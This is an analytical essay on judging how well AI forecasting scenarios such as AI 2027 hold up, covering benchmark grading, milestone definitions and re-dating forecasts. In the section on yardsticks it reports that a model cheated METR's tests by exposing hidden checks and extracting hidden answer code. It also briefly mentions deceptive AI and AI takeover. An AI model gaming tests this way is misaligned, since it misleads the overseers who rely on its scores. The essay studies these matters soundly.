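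The second check used SWE-bench Verified scores of 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 80% for Opus 4.1 in August. The AI Futures Project had put Opus 4.1 at 74.5%. The higher scores came from letting the system make several attempts at each problem and choose among them. *Checking in on AI-2027* accepted these scores because the test measures ability rather than cost. A commenter objected that scores obtained this way were already about 70% when the scenario came out. On that basis, AI had gained 12 points in six months, while the prediction implied 15 in five, so progress was a third slower than predicted.

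The other benchmark was OSWorld, which tests whether AI can carry out basic tasks on a computer. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted 65%, but by October a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, had replaced the original. Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on the new version, and a system built on GPT-5 reached 70% a few days later. Nobody could convert these figures into scores on the old test, since OpenAI's Operator had dropped from 38% to 31% between versions while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had risen from 28% to 36%. Aaron Staley, commenting on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, added that OSWorld probably had serious problems in how it marked answers.

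SWE-bench Verified also lost credibility in February 2026, when OpenAI stopped treating it as a good measure of the best coding models for two reasons. Some of its tests were faulty, which can make a model look worse than it is, and models had seen solutions during training, which can make them look better. A dated prediction about a benchmark therefore depends on the benchmark still measuring the same thing when the date arrives.

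A delay of "one month" is also larger than it sounds, because the forecast covered only a few months. The end of August is 150 days after 3 April, and Sonnet 4.5 came out after 179 days, so the multiplier is 0.84 even if its scores count as close enough. If the deadline was the beginning of August, the multiplier is 0.67, almost the same as in the later official grading.

Some graders use categories instead of speeds. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) sorts 53 claims into six groups: 14 are confirmed, three are ahead, ten are on track, four are behind, 13 are "emerging" and nine are not yet testable. The tracker's maker reported that 27 of the 53, or 51%, were at least on track. That share rises to 61% (27 of 44) without the claims that can't be tested yet, and to 87% (27 of 31) without the emerging ones as well. He also wrote that most predictions about capabilities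 were running late, which is hard to reconcile with only four claims being marked as behind.

His main finding was that dangers were arriving before the abilities that were supposed to produce them. His best example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was revealed in April 2026 to have found thousands of unknown security flaws by itself. He matched this with the story's Agent-2 in early 2027, which made it about a year early. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a forecaster matched the same hacking ability with a passage about the earlier Agent-1 in late 2025, which made it a few months late. Even when a story gives clear dates, a grader has to judge which fictional event matches the real one.

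If the tracker is right that coding scores are late and hacking is early, that also counts against using a single pace. A multiplier of 0.75 means that everything in the story happens in the same order, only later.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had helped with the original timelines forecast, also looked for political parallels. In the story, the US Defense Department expands its contracts with OpenBrain in early 2026, and by May 2027 the company has sidelined or fired some people who sympathise with AI safety. In reality, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and in February 2026 the defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused some of the government's terms. FutureSearch saw the same political logic in both, though a government's dispute with a company is quite different from a company dismissing some of its staff.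 FutureSearch's forecaster admitted he couldn't measure how many details were right or how close they were. He called the similarities unnerving, but moved his forecast for the superhuman coder only from 2032 to 2031.

These graders varied in independence, but none was a sceptic. The tracker's maker and the writer of *Checking in on AI-2027* both said the scenario affected them strongly when they first read it. A hostile grader would probably have chosen different claims and judged fewer of them to have come true.

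### Two older predictions

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* earlier, when hardly anyone outside research had talked to an AI, so its predictions have had longer to fail. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that someone who didn't check the date might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since.

The scenario underestimated some developments and overestimated others. In its 2025 chapter, AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts, but Meta presented Cicero, which ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league, about three years earlier, in November 2022. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. The scenario also had Kamala Harris winning in 2024, which she did not. Readers could check each of these predictions because Kokotajlo had given a year, but stretching or compressing the scenario's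 timeline by a single factor would not correct all three.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades the essays and lists in advance what would change the grades, which makes it harder to change the standard later. It also compares Aschenbrenner's date with other forecasts. Metaculus users gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, and the typical expert forecast had moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years. Opinion has moved closer to Aschenbrenner's view, but this can't show that he was right about 2027, because all the forecasts could be too early.

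### What a good grade is evidence for

A scenario may still be better than the alternatives if events move at only 65% or 75% of the speed it predicted. One commenter on the October 2025 check wished that someone had published a slower story with predictions for the same benchmarks. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had underestimated it too. Those who overestimated it were mostly the leaders of AI companies, and only by a little. By this standard, a scenario that was somewhat too fast was a fairly good guide to the period.

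Being right about 2025 is weaker evidence about takeoff, because forecasters can agree on next year's test scores and still differ by years on when AI will automate research. Lifland and Kokotajlo shared the predictions in *AI 2027*, but their median dates for AGI were three years apart. Another commenter on the October check doubted that AI would soon automate research, yet expected events before 2027 to go much as the story described. High marks in a survey like the one Epoch AI analysed are also weaker evidence about takeoff.

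Bayes' rule shows how little such agreement should change a reader's mind. Suppose she gives takeoff by 2028 a 20% chance. She thinks that results like those of 2025 had a 50% chance if takeoff is that close and a 40% chance if it isn't. After seeing the results, her probability should be

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.24

so it rises by only four points. If the results had only a 10% chance without an early takeoff, it would rise to 56%. A prediction is a strong test when people who reject the story expect something else.

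Forecasters disagree about how much the evidence will sharpen before takeoff. Newman argued that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect a slower, messier path make similar predictions about the period before very capable AI exists. Lifland thought there would be plenty of evidence before then, but that it would need careful interpretation and people might not change their minds. The AI Futures Project still expected it to be hard to know by the end of 2026 whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

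Uplift should separate the two views best, because an early takeoff depends on AI speeding up AI research. But uplift is also one of the hardest quantities to measure. METR's experiment found that early-2025 tools slowed programmers down, while the median estimate from Anthropic's technical staff was later that AI doubled their coding speed. Staff can misjudge their own speed, and research speeds up less than coding does, because researchers still have to wait for computing power.

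By November 2026, graders using different measures had reached opposite conclusions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at the lower end the lead would shrink or disappear. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

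Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, analysed records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* implies. Naam thinks that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. Both results could be true if Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, or if AI can speed up research substantially while still failing at long tasks. Anthropic has not published task data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether either explanation is right.

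## How would anyone know that a milestone clock has started?

Graders could work out how far reality lagged behind *AI 2027* because each prediction was tied to a known month. In a milestone-indexed scenario, predictions are set for some time after the starting milestone, so nobody can show that the scenario is running late until that milestone arrives. For example, Dario Amodei thought that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. Biologists can judge his claim between 2032 and 2037 if powerful AI arrives in 2027, but not until at least 2055 if it arrives in 2050.

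The wait would be less of a problem if everyone could recognise the milestone. Suppose a story has governments sign a treaty within a year of AI automating its own research, and real governments sign one in June 2029. A reader who accepted a company's announcement that it had automated research in January 2027 will conclude that the story was wrong, because the treaty took almost two and a half years. A reader who thought the announcement premature and dates the milestone to January 2029 will conclude that it was right. The author could also defend a failed prediction by deciding afterwards that the milestone hadn't arrived.

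### The dispute over AGI

People already disagree in this way about AGI. Around the start of 2026, the policy analyst Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of it, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence, pointing out that Opus 4.5 couldn't yet run a vending machine at a profit and lagged behind people at learning on the job. The clock in a scenario that counts from AGI would have started for Ball but not for Cotra, although they were discussing the same model and definition.

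Cotra didn't think this argument was very interesting. People read phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" very differently, so she proposed a more concrete milestone, a completely self-sufficient AI population. If every human suddenly died, these AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely. They would need robots to maintain the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. To keep growing, they would also have to mine raw materials, make new chips and eventually invent new technology.

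She thought such a population might exist within five years and probably would within ten. She expected many people who think AGI is already here to find that forecast absurd. She saw this as an advantage of the milestone, because it makes clear a disagreement that people can miss when they talk about "AGI".

### What a usable starting milestone needs

A starting milestone has to be visible to people outside the company that reaches it, or they will depend on the company's word for when the clock started. The milestone should also be hard to reach on a technicality. In 1984 a publisher brought out a book of prose and poetry by a computer program called Racter. The book was interesting mainly because a computer had written it, but anyone counting from "the first book written by a computer" would have started then, decades before computers could write well.

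A milestone also needs to happen at a single point in time. AI's contribution to research grows gradually, so "AI speeds up research" could describe almost any year since programmers began using AI. Setting a numerical threshold helps, provided that the measurement doesn't repeatedly rise above and fall below it.

The milestone also has to keep its meaning as it gets close. When AGI seemed decades away, it hardly mattered whether the term meant matching an average worker or the best expert. Current systems beat experts at some tasks and fail at others that a new employee could manage, so the choice of definition can now change the date of AGI by years.

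An author may have to give up some precision to choose a more relevant milestone. The AI Futures Project's test for TED-AI uses a precise figure, 95% of remote jobs, but the date an AI passes it depends on how hard the last few per cent are, which may have little to do with how dangerous the AI is. A milestone such as "AI could take over the world" is closer to what worries people. Cotra considered something similar and found it too confusing, partly because it isn't clear what counts as a takeover.

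Cotra's own milestone, AI self-sufficiency, is hard to meet on a technicality and would still mean something if it were a year away. But nobody can test it without killing everyone, and she expected an ambiguous period in which robots and AI do most of the work and it isn't clear how replaceable the remaining humans are. The milestone could also come too late to start a takeoff scenario. Cotra thought AI might take control of the world while still depending on people for physical work, and she warned against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions. She offered the milestone as something to forecast, and it suits that purpose better than starting a scenario's clock.

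### Candidates from 2026

Most of the recent stories about takeoff count time from the automation of AI research, but that phrase has both broad and narrow meanings. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development. By that definition, the clock has probably been running for years. The other extreme is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this point.

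During 2026, AI companies and METR reported on four possible milestones between or near these extremes:

| Candidate | Who measures it | Result | What a story would count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern | OpenAI | Reached, according to OpenAI in September | AI that does well-defined research tasks under human direction |
| Share of AI research that Claude leads | Anthropic | 26% in August | Any share the author chooses |
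| Sustained doubling of progress because of AI | Anthropic | Not met in September | A large speed-up, with people still involved |
| Fully automated AI research | METR, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reached in June | AI that can do the research without people |

OpenAI set itself the goal of building the intern by September 2026. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that OpenAI had succeeded "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines the intern as a system that takes direction from people and can do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't state how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have, and OpenAI itself judged whether the goal had been met.

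The company did publish some of its evidence. It used AI to classify whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An intern may need help, so this doesn't refute the claim, but people could easily disagree about whether the milestone came in September or is still some way off.

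A story that began with OpenAI's intern would open with people still setting research priorities and deciding which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 18 months after its target for the intern. An author could use that interval without either date, but it would still be unclear when the 18 months began.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index of how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs, but the index has no built-in starting point. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work when it can complete most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic used internal records, including Slack messages, to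 estimate that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

An author who wanted to count from this index would have to choose a percentage. If the share rose steadily from 1% to 26%, it passed 10% in April and 25% in August. A prediction that something will happen "within a year" would then be due in April or August 2027, depending on the threshold. An author who waited to see what happened before choosing could pick the later threshold to make a late prediction look on time.

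The share of work that AI leads is also a poor guide to how much faster research is going. Suppose AI takes over 26% of researchers' work and does it instantly, while everything else takes as long as before. The researchers then finish in 74% of the time, so they work about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, or smaller, because experiments still have to wait for computing power.

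According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems so they can monitor the figures. That would make the figures easier to trust, though a scenario author would still have to choose a threshold.

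### Doubling the pace of progress

Another of Anthropic's criteria, a sustained doubling in the pace of progress caused by AI, is closer to what matters for takeoff. Anthropic concluded in its September 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, that this had not happened. The criterion sets a numerical threshold, and a company can't meet it by having AI write a lot of unimportant code. But applying it requires estimating how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe.

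METR's October estimate for Anthropic put the overall pace at 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone had raised it to 1.8 times the historical rate, just short of the criterion. With the same share, AI's effect would be about 1.2 times at the low end of METR's range and 2.6 times at the high end, so Anthropic may have passed the milestone or may be far from it.

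Although METR had much better access than the public does, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. As a result, readers can learn roughly what METR thinks but have little means of checking it.

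The word "sustained" adds a further delay. If it means six months, nobody can confirm the milestone until at least six months after the doubling began. A prediction about the first six months would fall due before anyone could be sure the clock had started.

### When the yardstick fails

Evaluators outside the company can check a milestone based on a test score, but the score may be unreliable if the model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the tests. In one case it exposed hidden checks, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

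The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does. It was 71 hours, with a 95% range from 13 hours to more than 11,000, when METR left those attempts out, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. If a scenario's starting milestone had been a time horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week, the clock would have started under the second and third methods but not the first.

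It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had shared, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is a reasonable way to rule out a distant milestone, but it would be much less useful when the milestone is close and a small difference between models could matter.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR said the review hadn't changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information. METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

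A company's claim that it has not reached a milestone also needs checking. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the danger from automated research was very low, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined its reasoning. Anthropic judged its model's abilities mainly from a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR also objected that research could speed up considerably before AI automated all of it, so a scenario whose clock starts only at full automation might start too late.

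Revenue is easier to see from outside. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration could come from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI only three- to fourfold.

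Combined revenue can grow faster each year even when no company's growth rate rises. If two companies start with equal revenue, and one grows 3.5-fold every year while the other grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold in the first year and about 8.3-fold in the second. Revenue would therefore be a visible but ambiguous milestone, and it would not directly measure whether AI is doing research.

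*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies and outside organisations track several measures together, such as how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget is spent on capital. Several measures would be harder to game than one, but a scenario author would still need a rule for when the measures conflict.

### Greenblatt's test for "powerful AI"

Anthropic has given its own milestone a date. In March 2025 it told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", the starting point of Amodei's essay, in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to turn this into a claim that could fail. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI would have three abilities:

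- It could do virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would.
- In most scientific fields, it could do virtually all the research that people at a given company or laboratory can do remotely.
- It could do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, though there might not be enough computing power to do them all at once.

Greenblatt would consider the prediction false if AI clearly had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027. He gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic's confidence was harder to establish because its statements ranged from "we expect" to "could", so Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50%. Predictions made with 50% confidence often fail, so he cautioned against reading too much into a single failure. But if this one failed, he wanted the people who made it to admit that and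 change their views.

He also wanted to know sooner than July 2027. Anthropic had published few predictions for the months in between, so he worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to the events that should come before it. He kept the order of events in *AI 2027* but shortened the time between them. He estimated that the real world in October 2025 was at about June 2025 in the story, and that AI as capable as Anthropic's powerful AI appeared in the story around September 2027. Those 27 months of the story had to fit into 17 real months, so each step could take only about 60% as long.

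In the resulting timeline, AI makes Anthropic's research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times by June and five times by September. It fully automates their work in December and the rest of AI research in February 2027. Greenblatt himself expected AI to make engineers only about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026. If the June checkpoint was met, he planned to raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%. The checkpoints let people with very different forecasts see before the deadline which forecast was proving more accurate.

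They are still hard to compare with later evidence. Greenblatt thought that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. METR's central estimate for Anthropic implies that AI was already speeding up progress by about 80% in October 2026. If both are right, Anthropic's engineers were more than ten times as fast, well ahead of the September checkpoint. That is hard to reconcile with Claude leading only about a quarter of the company's research work in August. METR's estimate may be too high, Greenblatt's conversion may be too low, or AI may be helping with parts of research other than engineering.

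Greenblatt thought that AI company employees would find it fairly easy to tell whether AI had automated their research, but that judging other kinds of work would be slower and messier. Outsiders might have to wait longer if a company kept its strongest systems for internal use. He still expected good public evidence to appear before long, because companies would release similar systems or become more open about what they had. Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies may publish their conclusions well before they publish the evidence.

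### What readers can check without agreeing on the start

A milestone-indexed scenario can be wrong before its clock starts. If an author writes that governments will begin inspecting data centres only after AI has automated coding, and they begin earlier, the order is wrong. Readers can see this without a date for automated coding, as long as everyone agrees that it hasn't happened yet.

Some predictions about order contain little information, however, because the definitions of the events already settle most of the order. Suppose the events are AI that does all of a company's coding, AI that does all of its research, superintelligence, and talks between the United States and China. Research includes coding, and superintelligence is better than people at both, so the definitions put the three AI milestones in order. The author is only predicting where the talks come, which leaves four possible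 orders instead of the 24 that four unrelated events would have.

Readers can also check some intervals while they argue about the start. If event 2 comes d₂ after the starting milestone M and event 3 comes d₃ after it, then the time between them is:

t₃ − t₂ = (M + d₃) − (M + d₂) = d₃ − d₂

The time between two events in a scenario doesn't depend on when the milestone clock started. Suppose talks begin 15 months after AI automates coding and a treaty follows at 21 months. Readers can check whether the negotiations take six months even if they can't agree on when AI automated coding.

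When an interval begins at the starting milestone, the prediction has to allow for uncertainty about when the milestone occurred. Suppose readers agree only that it came between April and August 2026, and the predicted event happens in June 2027. The interval is then between 10 and 14 months, so a prediction of "within 18 months" was right, but nobody can tell whether a prediction of "within a year" was.

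Conditional claims, of the form "within a year of X, Y", can be much more exact than the stories that contain them. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. To test a claim like that, readers would need to know how much automation counts, how many years fit into how many months, and how to measure a year of progress. A well-formed claim settles such questions in advance, as in this invented example:

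> If two outside evaluators with access to an AI company's records both report that AI has at least doubled the company's pace of research for three months in a row, there is a 70% chance that both will report the same about a second company within 12 months of the later report.

The clock starts on the date of a published report, so readers don't have to agree on when the doubling began. If the evaluators disagree with each other, the clock hasn't started. The claim also matters for takeoff because it concerns how long one company can stay ahead. A year without a second company would count against the author.

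By contrast, the forecast "Once AI begins to transform research, society will soon face unprecedented disruption" could never be proven wrong. Some people would say that AI began to transform research years ago, while others would say it hasn't started. "Soon" sets no deadline, and people can find unprecedented disruption in almost any decade.

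## How fast does a dated scenario go out of date, and does re-dating excuse the error?

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out. His median had been 2027 since December 2022. He attributed the change mostly to an argument that Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about how far AI would still have to go after mastering the existing benchmarks. But he suspected that he found the argument convincing because recent events, such as a slowdown in the gains from pretraining (the first stage of training a language model), had already changed his intuitions.

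### The forecasts up to November 2026

The AI Futures Project has published a history of both men's medians for AGI, by which it means TED-AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
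| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row applies a shift that the AI Futures Project reported in April 2026, when both medians moved about a year and a half earlier.

Between 2021 and the publication of *AI 2027*, Lifland's median forecast moved 29 years and Kokotajlo's moved one. Both then shifted to later dates. In the nine months to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved back by about two and a half years, so his expected wait grew from a little over three years to nearly five. By then, a reader who took the title as the current view of Kokotajlo, who led the project, would have been almost four years off.

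Forecasts for the automation of coding are separate from forecasts for AGI. When the scenario came out, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, a year before his median for AGI. In April 2026, his median for the automated coder, a less demanding milestone, moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Comparing Kokotajlo's January figure for AGI (December 2030) with his April figure for the automated coder (mid-2028) would suggest a shift of two and a half years, a year more than the actual change.

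Part of the April change came from measurements. METR had revised its test of how long a task AI can complete, newer models had done well on it, and Kokotajlo now thought that the length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Another part came from his judgement of how capable an automated coder must be. He had assumed that it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, but he lowered this to one year after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do. The lower requirement removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate, so perhaps a third of his shift came from this change in judgement.

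The forecasts became slightly shorter over the summer, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo then gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029.

Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. The biggest reason was METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress, from which they calculated that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

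A year earlier, the same quantity had moved the forecasts in the opposite direction. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. Then METR estimated that AI was already helping a great deal. The group tried to work out why its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

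Anthropic's redactions also make it unclear how far METR's estimate can be relied on. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much. In contrast to METR's estimate, Ramez Naam's figures on real tasks at OpenAI are well behind the scenario.

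In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He agreed with the direction of the revisions but thought many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. If he is right, the date of a revision can depend more on when the forecaster started paying attention to the evidence than on when the evidence appeared.

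Later in November, Kokotajlo discussed his views with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research in 2027 "slightly more likely than not" but said it might come in 2028 or 2029. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

2027 had come to look too early, but within two years of publication the whole team took it seriously again, though for a different milestone. It was the median year for AGI at the time of the first draft, but by November 2026 it was the likely year for an AI that can take over AI research, which arrives in August in the story.

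### Why the story kept its year

When Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, he and his colleagues considered setting the story about a year later. They decided against it because rewriting it would have taken a lot of time and, they thought, hardly changed its implications. They put his later median in a footnote instead. Kokotajlo says they would have rewritten the story if the separate timelines forecast had persuaded them that 2027 was no longer plausible.

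That was a reasonable trade-off for many of the story's claims. Using an AI that deceives its developers to build its successor is about as dangerous in 2028 as in 2027, and the case for preparing early is about as strong. The politics depend more on the year. If the story's takeoff had taken place over 2028, it would have overlapped with an American presidential campaign, and superintelligence would have arrived a month after the vote. A president in his last year in office, with his party fighting to keep the White House, might handle both the company and China differently.

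The decision also shows a weakness of calendar dating that has little to do with forecasting skill. Kokotajlo could change his median in a single social media post, but changing the scenario would have taken a team weeks or months. Whenever a forecast is much easier to update than the story built on it, the two will stop matching. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph to the scenario's introduction explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later, but they left the story itself unchanged.

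### Moving the dates by formula

There is a cheaper way to update a scenario than rewriting it. The author keeps the events in order and stretches or compresses the time between publication and each event, using the pace measured so far:

new date = start + (old date − start) / pace

In the February 2026 grading, real progress was about 0.65 times as fast as in *AI 2027*. The story came out at the start of April 2025, and its takeoff runs from the start of January 2027 (21 months later) to the end of December 2027 (33 months later). At that pace, 21 and 33 months become 32.3 and 50.8 months, so the takeoff would run from December 2027 to June 2029. This matches the AI Futures Project's own range of late 2027 to mid-2029.

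Small differences in pace move these dates a long way:

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as written) | January 2027 | December 2027 | 12 months |
| 0.9 | March 2027 | April 2028 | 13 months |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 | 16 months |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 | 18 months |
| 0.6 | March 2028 | November 2029 | 20 months |

The group's August estimate of 70–90% therefore gives a range of about seven months for the start of takeoff and almost eleven for its end. Later events shift more because the formula lengthens the whole timeline, including the takeoff.

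Describing a pace as "25% slower" is ambiguous, and the two readings give different dates. In October 2025 a LessWrong user noted that benchmark results due in four months had taken about five, called this 25% slower, and moved the wildest part of the scenario from January 2027 to June 2027. June is correct if everything takes 25% longer, which means progress at 0.8 times the predicted pace. If "25% slower" means three quarters of the predicted pace, the date is August.

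The formula assumes that the pace measured so far will continue, and this assumption matters more than the measurement. At the end of 2025 the real world was about three months behind the story. If progress matched the story's speed from then on, takeoff would begin in April 2027, but the formula puts it in December. The other eight months of delay are a forecast about 2026 and 2027, although they look like a result of the grading.

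The AI Futures Project didn't expect the pace to stay constant, because it thought computing power and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly in later years. When it used its model to adjust for this, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

A single pace also can't describe a story whose parts come true at different speeds. In February 2026, the measure of how much AI speeds up AI research had the lowest grade, 0.17. In November, the group calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the story: 19 months after publication, it had reached a level that the story reaches after 24 months, a pace of about 1.26. At that pace, the formula puts the start of takeoff in August 2026. Yet Anthropic reported in September that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area of research the company measured. Either the estimate of the speed-up was too high, or AI can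 accelerate research a good deal before it automates coding. In the second case, the story has the relationship between the two wrong, and changing the dates will not fix it.

Kokotajlo gave the method little weight. In August 2026, a pace of 75% implied an automated coder in mid-2027, but he moved his own forecast earlier by only one month in response.

### "Off on timing"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from experts on politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he lists the defences they used when a prediction failed. One was that they had been just off on timing, and the event was still on its way. An expert who has predicted the break-up of a country can use this defence every year that the country survives.

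The defence is sometimes true, which is why people find it hard to resist. A forecaster who expects a milestone in 2028 and sees it arrive in 2030 was much closer than one who expected it never to happen. Re-dating can also be exactly what a careful forecaster should do. Suppose she gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. If 2028 begins without it, and she has learned nothing else, her probability for the end of 2031 should be

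(0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.33

Her median has moved beyond 2031 even though her views on how AI works haven't changed, so it would be a mistake to keep the old date.

She may also become less sure of the date. A reader asked the AI Futures Project how much another year of data should narrow its forecast for the automated coder. The project replied that uncertainty should fall on average but could grow if the milestone began to look more distant, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years.

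In 2025 a LessWrong user proposed 2028 as a review date, when people who fear an AI catastrophe should consider chilling out if the world still feels basically as it did in 2025. He worried that by then people would either have forgotten *AI 2027* or be using its failure to dismiss other warnings about AI. A commenter whose median was 2030–2032 replied that in 2028 he would still feel there were probably only a few years left, unless the cause of the delay clearly ruled out the early 2030s too. He added that a lot depended on what "feels basically like today" meant.

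Both had a point. A forecaster with the commenter's median has no reason to abandon her view in 2028, but in the example above she should lower her probability for the next four years from a half to a third, unless progress in the meantime justifies a higher figure. A review date is useful because it prompts her to recalculate. Adding a measurable condition would make it more useful, since after three more years of new models people may not remember what 2025 felt like.

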